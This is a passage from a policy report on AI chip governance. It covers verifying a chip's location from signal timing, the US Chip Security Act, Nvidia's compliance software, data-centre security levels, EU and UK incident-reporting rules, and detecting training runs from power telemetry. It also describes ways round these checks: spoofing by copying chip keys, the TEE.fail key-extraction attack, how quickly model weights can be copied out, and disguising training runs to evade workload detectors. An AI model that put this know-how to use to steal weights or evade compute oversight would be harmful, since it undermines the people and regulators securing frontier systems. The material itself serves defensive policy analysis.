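That electronic identity also makes it possible to check a chip from a distance. A modern data-centre chip contains a secret cryptographic key with which it can sign messages, and outsiders can verify the signature without learning the key. The check has four steps:

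1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The server verifies the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip and that nobody prepared it in advance.
4. The server converts the time that has passed into a maximum distance.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways:

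maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server.

The chip may be much closer than 1,000 km. Cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment briefly holds each message, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If signing and network equipment take up 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal spent only 6 in the cable and the chip is at most 600 km away. The server cannot separate these delays from travel time, so it has to allow for the full 1,000 km. Delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

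Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, points out that a smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so interference only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which is itself suspicious. Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore, and normally replies in 6 milliseconds. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

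The figure of 200 km per millisecond applies to ordinary glass fibre. Radio links and lasers between satellites carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would use that speed instead. The 10-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,500 km, but a reply from Shenzhen to Singapore would still take more than 17 milliseconds.

The reply time to one server shows only that the chip is somewhere within a circle around that server. A second server gives a second circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap. Suppose two servers are 1,000 km apart on an east–west line, and each receives a reply in 6 milliseconds. Each circle has a radius of 600 km and an area of about 1.1 million square kilometres. The overlap is a lens 200 km wide and about 660 km from north to south, with an area of about 90,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Portugal. A third server,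 600 km north of the midpoint between the other two, receives a reply in 5 milliseconds, so the chip is within 500 km of it. The chip must therefore be in the northern tip of the lens, which measures about 230 km from north to south.

### Accuracy, cost and weak points

Transformer reports that engineers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia H100s, using Google's cloud servers as landmarks. Neither Transformer nor Dorsey gives a measured error for the demonstration, and the accuracy figures in the debate are better read as expectations than as test results. Dorsey expects the method to identify the right country. In *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km) but gives no test data.

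A single server can confirm that a chip is within 80 km only if the whole round trip, including the time for signing, takes no more than 0.8 milliseconds. The landmark server must therefore be very close to the data centre. Much less precision is enough in Malaysia, which is well over 1,000 km from the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out.

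The method looks cheap. Transformer reports estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank where Grunewald works, that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The world would also need an estimated 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher figure would buy only about 30 AI servers. Using existing cloud servers, as in the demonstration, could cost less. These estimates exclude the cost of staff to investigate failed checks, which could easily be the larger expense.

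Chips would often miss location checks for innocent reasons. If vendors tracked a million chips abroad and 1% missed a monthly check because of repairs, power cuts or network faults, investigators would have 10,000 cases a month to explain. Some data centres are "air-gapped", with no connection to outside networks. Chips there could not reply at all, so suppliers would need site visits or attestations to confirm where the chips are.

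The security of the timing method also depends on how well the hardware protects the key, because anyone who copied the key could answer from another place. A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip. If a company in Shenzhen rents 800 H100s in Warsaw, they will all pass every location check, even though their operator needs a licence under the remote access rule. Location verification helps to enforce the controls on where chips may go, but enforcing the controls on customers still requires identity checks.

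### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others from both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. Two months later the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips. Huizenga (2026) offered a revised text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, on 28 June as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. Negotiators may have changed details since.

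His text covers the 3A090 chips, the 4A090 computers, the related ".z" items and close equivalents, but only if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and all chips inside the United States. Foundries must equip chips with these mechanisms only if they also design the chips, so TSMC is exempt.

Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that a supplier exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism could be:

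- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations by a company with headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary, or another company that Commerce considers reliable;
- timed signals between the chip and a landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

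A company that relied on attestations would also have to certify that it kept continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might require only signed attestations from an American cloud company in Malaysia but timed signals from a new local company.

The duty applies to exports, reexports and transfers, so it is doubtful whether it would cover chips already abroad that stay where they are. Commerce would have a separate power to verify the location and ownership of any covered chip that has gone abroad. It could also keep a register of where each chip is and who uses it, and require designers, sellers, distributors and others in the supply chain to provide the information.

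If the president signed the Act on 20 December 2026, the deadlines would be:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | 18 July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes draft rules | 270 days | 16 September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and requires a mechanism for chips sent abroad | One year | 20 December 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first assessment of possible improvements | Two years | 20 December 2028 |
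| Commerce may require improved mechanisms, if it finds them appropriate | Two years after that assessment | 20 December 2030 |

The strictness of verification would depend largely on Commerce. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March, which required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable" and a final rule making suppliers report chips that failed verification. In Huizenga's June text, the duty extends only to what Commerce itself recommends to Congress, and the final rule "may" include a reporting requirement. Commerce could still build a strict system under this wording, but if it were reluctant, it could require little more than annual paperwork.

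Commerce could also waive requirements, but only after finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export control powers have not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips outside the scheme. It would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before any waiver. Breaking the Act's rules would count as breaking US export control law.

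*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026 House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval they needed. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), published on 9 December, reports that the House's final version of the bill includes the Act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances are good. Suppliers will have no duties under the Act until the president signs it, and most of the practical duties will not apply until Commerce issues its rules.

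### What Nvidia has done

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software's readings could also indicate which country a chip is in, but would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Customers could choose whether to use the location service.

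On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for non-US "neoclouds" (compute providers that specialise in AI chips). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that they will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for BIS audits. The programme also includes on-site checks after shipment, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026). Nvidia is hiring a chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board. The announcement came days before the chief executive testified to Congress about export controls.

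The requirement is Nvidia's policy rather than law, so a neocloud that refuses may lose its supply of Nvidia chips but does not break a US export rule by refusing alone. On an ordinary reading, the requirement leaves out foreign universities, telephone companies and manufacturers that buy chips for their own use, as well as American companies' data centres abroad. It also does not cover chips from AMD or any other vendor.

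Requiring a company to account for every chip through the software is best suited to cloud companies like Megaspeed, the suspected smuggler in Singapore, because they would find a missing batch hard to explain. The requirement would probably not cover a distributor that resells its chips at once and then closes down, since it would never run a cloud.

Fleet Intelligence would also not detect a smuggled chip if its new owner did not install the software. BIS would have to compare the chips that appear in Fleet Intelligence with Nvidia's sales records and ask about those that are missing. According to AiSeek, Nvidia has said that the software runs on more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is far fewer than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, so most Nvidia chips do not run it. Many of those chips, however, are in the United States, where export diversion is a different problem.

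### Whether suppliers can do it

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, joined other trade bodies in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the association opposed the bill and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

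Foster, one of the bill's sponsors and a member of the House science committee, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had said something different to him in private. He said its representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this, so the evidence for the remark is Foster's own account, and he wants the bill to pass.

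His account is still plausible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes an earlier Nvidia statement that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and the company has since required overseas customers to use software that verifies location. Nvidia would therefore struggle to argue that checking the location of a cooperative customer's chips is impossible.

The association's objection is stronger when applied to the whole industry. Its members sell different chips, some of which may lack the H100's security features, and a method that works in a demonstration can fail in thousands of data centres with different networks and firewalls. Supporters reply that the industry demands proof from worldwide deployment but opposes that deployment. The Act partly settles this argument by requiring Commerce to study feasibility and cost before writing the rules, and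 by allowing audits and attestations where timed signals do not work.

Critics also objected to the deadline in the 2025 version of the bill. It gave the industry 180 days, and they said major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. But the timing method may not need a new design. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has estimated that suppliers could introduce the system in as little as six months. Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to mandate location features that need physical changes to hardware, so the objection is now much weaker.

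### Fears of backdoors and lost customers

Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, after American politicians proposed tracking them. Nvidia responded that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and that both would be a bad idea. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor would give someone hidden access to it. Locating a chip with timed signals requires neither, but Nvidia still worries that foreign buyers who distrust any American tracking may choose Huawei instead.

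The Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates the Act's text when it replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. Under Huizenga's version, nothing in the Act may be construed to direct Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) Commerce therefore has no duty under the Act to require a kill switch, but the clause does not stop a vendor from building one, and another clause preserves all of Commerce's other export control powers. Foreign customers would probably find this less reassuring than a ban.

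The group's reply on privacy has a similar weakness, because Huizenga's text would allow Commerce to keep its own register of the location and user of every covered chip abroad. The group argues that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, which may have been true of an earlier version. The register would not include what the chips compute, but some governments may still object to an American agency holding a list of their companies' computing power. Commerce would also have to propose how the rules could work in countries that restrict data transfers.

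A location check reveals little compared with what operators already collect about each chip, such as temperature and power consumption. Control of the software is a more serious security concern, because someone who can install firmware that makes a chip answer a landmark server could, in principle, install other firmware too. Customers already take that risk when they accept a vendor's updates. They could reduce it if the vendor published the code for the location check and let them decide when to install it, and if independent experts confirmed that the code did nothing else.

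Supporters also argue that tracking could help exports. If Washington cannot tell whether chips stay in Malaysia, it is likely to restrict sales to Malaysia in general, as BIS did in November 2026. A Malaysian company that now needs a licence for every server might gladly accept tracked chips if it could get them without one. The Act takes a step in this direction by requiring Commerce's report to Congress to include any recommendations for more flexible export controls on chips with security mechanisms. But Commerce would not have to loosen its controls, and until it does, foreign customers would bear the burden of tracking without getting easier access to chips. Beijing has denounced the export measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to a July report (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

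### Complaints that the Act is too weak

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, wants a stricter law. She objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones, since an owner who expects inspectors can move incriminating equipment before they arrive. She points to nuclear inspections, which include visits at short notice. Her point is sound, but Commerce could solve the problem itself, because the word "periodic" doesn't prevent it from requiring surprise visits.

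The frequency of the checks may matter just as much. Suppose a shell company orders 1,000 chips every three months and sends each batch to China. With a yearly audit, the company could receive four batches before anyone noticed. If the vendor required a timed signal within a month of delivery, it would notice the first batch was missing before shipping the second. The first batch would still be lost, since the chips would keep working in China, but the vendor could refuse the second order and give BIS recent evidence to investigate.

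Rehman's other complaint is that the deadlines are too long. Congress doubled the time for the initial requirement from 180 days to a year, and improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. If they continued at that rate, the additional 185 days would be worth about:

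140,000 × 185 ÷ 365 ≈ 71,000 chips

That is an upper limit on the harm from the delay, because no mechanism would catch every shipment and the estimate is uncertain. Taking time also has some merit, since a rushed system that produced thousands of false alarms could overwhelm BIS's few investigators and discredit the method. But Commerce could act before the deadlines, starting with timed signals for the newest Nvidia chips, which already have the necessary features, while it worked out rules for everything else.

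Rehman would also make the register of chips compulsory, with good reason. A landmark server can confirm the location of every chip that replies, but without a list of which chips should be where, nobody can tell how many failed to reply.

### Chips that would limit or report their own use

Location verification should be judged separately from chips that governments can switch off, though public debate often treats it as a step toward them. A location check reports where a chip is without changing how it operates. Some other designs would control what the owner can do with the chip or reveal how the owner uses it.

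| Design | Information sent out | Can it stop the chip? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip's identity and maximum distance from a server | No | Nvidia requires its own version for some customers; one option under the Chip Security Act |
| Usage report | How much computing the chip has done, or for what kind of work | No | Proposal only |
| Geofencing | Possibly none, if the chip determines its own location | Yes, outside the permitted area | The Act does not direct Commerce to require it |
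| Operating licence | The chip's identity, when its owner asks for permission | Yes, without a valid licence | Foster plans a bill |
| Kill switch | None needed | Yes, on command | The Act does not direct Commerce to require it |

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce stricter legislation in 2027 that would require owners to have licences to operate advanced chips. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This would address the main limitation of location checks, which is that a smuggled chip keeps working after someone notices it is missing. A Chinese laboratory would have little reason to buy a chip it could not run.

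An operating licence would also create a risk for honest owners that location checks do not. If chips had to renew their licences every day and the licensing system failed, a hospital or bank could lose the use of its chips, whereas the failure of a landmark server would leave a gap in an investigator's records. Longer licences would reduce that risk but give smugglers more time to use stolen chips. The US government could also refuse to renew foreign companies' licences during a trade dispute. That possibility would give foreign governments a much better reason for distrust than a signal that reveals which country a chip is in.

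Usage reports would be relevant to dangerous models trained anywhere, including in the United States, where the Chip Security Act does not apply. A signed count of a chip's operations could help a compute provider or regulator check whether a developer had trained a model above a reporting threshold, even if the developer split the work among several providers. But the count would not show whether the model was dangerous, and more detailed reports could expose the customer's trade secrets.

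The Act's later stages could bring the two kinds of technology closer together. When Commerce assesses possible improvements, it must consider ways to prevent tampering and can consider ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips. The clause on kill switches says that the Act does not direct Commerce to require controls that hinder a chip's operation, but it leaves unclear whether Commerce could choose to require them. Congress could remove that doubt by changing "direct" to "direct or authorise".

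## Protecting data centres and the models stored in them

A thief can steal a frontier model without moving a single chip. The weights of a model with 600 billion parameters fit in a file of 600 gigabytes, or 4,800 gigabits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, the copy takes:

4,800 ÷ 10 = 480 seconds, or eight minutes

Most other safeguards fail once someone steals a model's weights. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy, just as it cannot recall a published one. Export controls also become much less effective, because the thief does not have to pay for training and can run the model on a single server.

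Data-centre security does not protect everything that makes a model valuable, and compute providers can do little to prevent distillation or leaks of training methods. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so the copier needs only an account. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using it to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Training methods can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes.

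### Who secures what on rented machines

Cloud contracts usually divide security work under a principle called shared responsibility. The provider secures the building, the machines and the systems that divide them among customers, while the customer secures its accounts, code and data. The boundary depends on the product. For example, a developer that rents whole servers without an operating system has to install and patch one itself.

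Some of the work is beyond any customer, however skilled, and only the provider can:

- decide who enters the machine hall, and destroy worn-out drives;
- vet the technicians who handle the servers;
- check and update firmware, the low-level software that starts each machine, where malicious code can survive a complete reinstallation of the customer's system;
- keep tenants on separate networks and clear a chip's memory before the next tenant uses it;
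- install chips that keep data encrypted while in use.

If the provider leases its data hall, the landlord controls physical access, so the provider needs promises from the landlord like those it makes to its own customers. Physical theft is a real risk. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an expert estimate that thieves took over $100 million worth of components between June and October. They stole equipment rather than models, but a stolen drive containing unencrypted weights would give thieves the model too.

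Ordinary encryption protects weights on a drive or in a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing narrows that gap:

1. The processor starts in a protected mode and measures the firmware and software it has loaded.
2. It signs a report of those measurements with a key built into the hardware.
3. The customer's key server compares the report with an approved list.
4. If they match, the server releases the key, and the weights are decrypted only inside the protected area.

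Confidential computing should prevent the provider's administrators from reading the weights, even though they run the machine. The building must still be guarded, because a technician left unsupervised for a few hours is still a threat. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which a device costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, extracted the secret keys on which the signed attestation reports depend.

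A newer idea is to attach rules to the weights themselves. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a voluntary standard from the company OPAQUE. OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, some developers still keep model weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects them to confine weights to data centres. Developers can also cap how fast data leaves the cluster. At 10 megabits per second, a 600-gigabyte file of weights would take more than five days to copy, which leaves time to detect the theft. The cloud provider can enforce the cap on network equipment that an intruder in the developer's account cannot reach.

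### How secure frontier data centres are

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the think tank RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels according to which attackers a system can probably stop. A summary of the same name by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods, including bribing an employee and breaking into a network.

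| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources the report assumes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
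| SL5 | The same kind of agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The security levels are benchmarks, and no law in the EU, Britain or the United States requires a compute provider to reach one. The speaker in *Security* acknowledges that the laboratories do not publish the level they have reached, so it must be inferred from indirect evidence.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that large providers could stop opportunists but not patient, well-funded experts, which corresponds roughly to SL2. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protections for its most capable model, aimed at criminal groups and other non-state attackers. These protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company, so they fell a little short of SL3. Excluding sophisticated insiders is awkward for rented machines, because the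 provider's technicians are insiders too.

The best-defended frontier clusters are probably near SL3 today, and it would be surprising if any had reached SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a voluntary standard built on the US government's catalogue of security controls, is intended to achieve SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its 43 controls concentrate on facilities, hardware and workforce, because these take years to plan. A provider now building a data hall due to open in 2028 has therefore largely decided already whether that hall can reach SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level.

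### EU duties on cloud and data-centre operators

The EU's NIS2 directive, applied through national laws, requires cloud and data-centre companies of medium size or larger to manage risks to their systems. Their measures must include staff security, access control, encryption, backups and checks on their own suppliers. Senior managers must approve the measures, and the largest operators face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

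After a significant incident, an operator must send its national authority:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware;
- a final report within a month of that notification.

An EU regulation of October 2024 defines which incidents count as "significant" for cloud providers and data-centre operators. For a cloud provider, a suspected malicious breach of the confidentiality of data in its service counts, even if the service keeps running. For a data-centre operator, compromised physical access to the building also counts. A landlord could therefore have to report a break-in at a data centre even if it owns none of the computers inside.

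DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, has applied since January 2025. It lets the European financial supervisors designate technology companies as critical to the sector and oversee them directly. They designated the first 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Equinix. A lead supervisor can demand documents, inspect sites and issue recommendations. It can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate with its investigations.

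The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) aims to keep banks running and does not mention frontier models. AI developers may still benefit, because any tighter access controls a provider adds to a building for its banking customers also protect every other tenant there. DORA would not prompt such controls at a specialist AI cloud with no financial customers.

### The AI Act's duty on the developer

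Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The duty has been binding since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

A developer that rents its cluster cannot post guards or vet technicians itself, so it has to secure these protections by contract. This article of the Act puts no direct duty on the supplier. The Act's wider treatment of suppliers falls under the rules on monitoring. The developer will want the supplier to promise background checks, a record of everyone who handles the servers it rents, a deadline for reporting intrusions and some right of inspection. Large cloud providers rarely let customers inspect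 their data centres and usually offer independent auditors' certificates instead.

Developers with more bargaining power get better promises from suppliers. A developer that has committed $100 billion to a supplier can ask for a separate building, while a start-up that has just crossed 10²⁵ operations will probably sign the standard terms, even though both have the same legal duty.

### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

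The UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, *Data centres*, 2026), but the designation did not set minimum security requirements. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set them, but it had not become law by the end of November 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the bill again on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). Even after royal assent, the data-centre duties will begin only when ministers bring them into force through secondary legislation.

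The UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, sets out which data centres the bill would cover. A data centre that serves other companies would be covered if its computing equipment is rated at 1 megawatt or more, which is roughly 500 Blackwell Ultra chips. The threshold is 10 megawatts for one that serves only its owner. The bill would therefore cover developers with their own frontier clusters, whom rules that apply only to rental would miss. Operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, could enter premises, interview staff and impose fines.

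The deadlines would resemble the EU's, with a brief notification within 24 hours and a full one within 72. The UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025) adds that data-centre operators must report incidents that could have had a significant impact, even if they did not. After the full notification, operators must identify the customers likely to have been harmed and tell them why. The current rules give cloud providers 72 hours to report and do not require them to notify customers.

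Ministers kept adding to the bill as it went through Parliament. An amendment of 19 October is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. An earlier proposal to ban buying from risky vendors could matter more to chip vendors. Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK gov floats new essential services measures* that ministers were considering it.

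Singapore passed a law in October 2026 that will require licences for about two-thirds of its 70 data centres (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). Fines can reach 1 million Singapore dollars or 10% of local turnover.

### Security conditions in US export authorisations

The US government can attach security conditions to a data centre's permission to receive export-controlled chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a status for trusted data centres outside China and the other D:5 countries. Once BIS has approved a site, suppliers can ship the listed chips there without a separate licence each time (Nixon Peabody, *New data center validated end user authorization*, 2024). The approval letter can include binding conditions. Export Compliance Daily (2024) lists possible conditions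 such as new physical and digital security and a bar on access for people who work for organisations or countries "of concern".

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule added a standard list of security duties for approved data centres, in Supplement 10 to Part 748 of the EAR. Three paragraphs of the list were not due to apply until January 2026, according to JD Supra. By then, BIS had stopped enforcing the whole rule.

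The repeal of most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 did not sweep away every security condition:

| Condition | Position after November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Terms in a company's own licence or approval letter | Binding while the authorisation lasts, unless BIS changes them |
| Trusted data-centre status | Created by a separate rule in 2024, so repeal of the Diffusion Rule does not end it by itself |
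| Standard duties in Supplement 10 | Doubtful, since they came from the Diffusion Rule; operators need to check the current text |
| Security terms for H200 sales to China | Still required, under the separate rule of January 2026 |
| Export control on model weights | Repealed |

Now that the control on model weights is gone, US export rules protect American chips in foreign data centres much more than they protect the American models running on them.

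### A suspected theft in Frankfurt

Suppose an American developer rents a cluster near Frankfurt from a German compute provider. The developer sells its model in Europe and has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. At 3 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, an alarm shows that 600 gigabytes have left the cluster for an unknown server. By 9 a.m. the provider's engineers are reasonably certain that an intruder came in through the provider's management network. The legal deadlines for reporting the incident run from then, because EU rules allow a short initial assessment before a company counts as aware of an incident.

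| Who tells whom | Deadline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Provider tells developer | 11 a.m. Monday, if the contract allows two hours | Contract |
| Provider warns the German cybersecurity agency, the BSI | 9 a.m. Tuesday 2 March | NIS2, binding |
| Provider sends the BSI a fuller notification | 9 a.m. Thursday 4 March | NIS2, binding |
| Developer sends a first report to the EU's AI Office | Saturday 6 March | Code of practice, which puts five days on the AI Act's binding duty to report without undue delay |
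| Provider sends the BSI a final report | 4 April, if it sent the notification on 4 March | NIS2, binding |
| Provider tells BIS | Whatever date its authorisation sets, if any | Licence condition |

A developer whose shares trade in the United States must also tell investors within four business days of deciding that the theft is material. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires a report to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury. Under DORA, a bank that uses the same provider must file its own report if the intrusion seriously affects its services. The report is due within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank learns of it.

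The contract matters most in the first few hours after a theft, because the developer needs to know at once so that it can change its keys and look for other copies the intruder might reach. NIS2 requires providers to tell customers about incidents likely to disrupt their service, but a provider could argue that this doesn't cover copying a file, which disrupts nothing. The British bill would give the developer a clearer right to be told, but the provider could wait until it had sent its full notification, up to three days after discovering the theft.

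If the intruder had instead used a password stolen from one of the developer's researchers, the provider's systems would have worked as designed, and the provider might have nothing to report to the BSI. The developer would still have to report to the AI Office, and it would have to work out what had happened largely from its own records and whatever logs the provider had agreed to keep.

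## Monitoring large workloads, reporting them and cutting off service

The logs that help a compute provider trace an intruder also record how much computing each customer uses, and the provider can often tell from them whether the customer is training a model or running one. No general law in the United States or the EU requires providers to search for dangerous AI work in this way. The remote access rule requires some operators abroad to track how much computing they supply to certain customers, but it is almost entirely developers who must report frontier models to a government. Contracts mostly determine when a provider can cut off a customer.

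### Estimating the size of a job

A provider can estimate how many operations a customer has performed from its own billing records:

operations = chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved × seconds

The provider knows the number of chips and the time, and the chip's specification gives the peak speed. It has to estimate the share of the peak that the customer achieves, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-run training job. An H100-class chip has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that comes to 3.1 × 10²¹ operations per chip. The number of chips needed for 10²⁶ operations is therefore:

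10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips

A provider could hardly overlook a job of that size. Each H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so 32,000 of them need roughly 42 megawatts, not counting cooling. The estimate of operations is less certain. The same rental would yield 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations if the customer achieved 30% of the chips' peak performance, and 1.25 × 10²⁶ at 50%. This uncertainty matters only for customers close to a legal threshold.

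The same work takes far fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A developer that could train at that precision, again at 40% of peak speed, would need about 6,400 chips, or 90 racks. A rule that counted chips instead of operations would soon be out of date.

### Telling training from use

During training, thousands of chips work in sync. Each calculates its part of an update to the model, then waits while the chips exchange results. Power use rises and falls with this cycle, about once a second, and the machines send a lot of data to each other but little to the outside world. A model that answers the public's questions has many outside connections, busy and quiet hours, and no common cycle across the chips.

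Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could probably learn to classify workloads from such signs, and researchers have since tested this.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a program to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. The program was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagging about 3.1% of everything else.

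Because training is rare, that error rate would make most flags false. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs. The program would catch about 99 of them but would also flag about 300 of the other 9,900 jobs, so three flags in four would be false. The provider can avoid most of these false flags by using billing records to exclude small jobs before classifying the rest.

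These readings come from software on the server, which a provider can trust only if it controls that software. A customer that rents whole servers without an operating system could falsify them, as could a company that trains on its own machines and reports to a regulator. A sensor outside the computer avoids this problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a test in which a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, a program sorted work into training, running a model and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before. The clearest sign of training was the updating of the model's weights, which doesn't happen when a model is only being run.

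A regulator is unlikely to put a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter for a whole facility would be enough. The method tracks the once-a-second rhythm in power use as it drifts, and needs only two readings a second. In tests on simulated power data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Because it detects the rhythm rather than training itself, other work with a similar cycle would also set it off.

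Together the three studies make it likely that a provider can recognise an ordinary large training run, but none tested a real cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used servers with up to eight chips, and the models in Gargiulo and Kulp's test had at most 21 billion parameters.

### Disguising or dividing a job

A customer can hide a training run by changing the run's pattern, though this usually has drawbacks. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with other work or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Their program still recognised most disguises that were new to it, but its accuracy on the hardest ones fell to between 43% and 87%.

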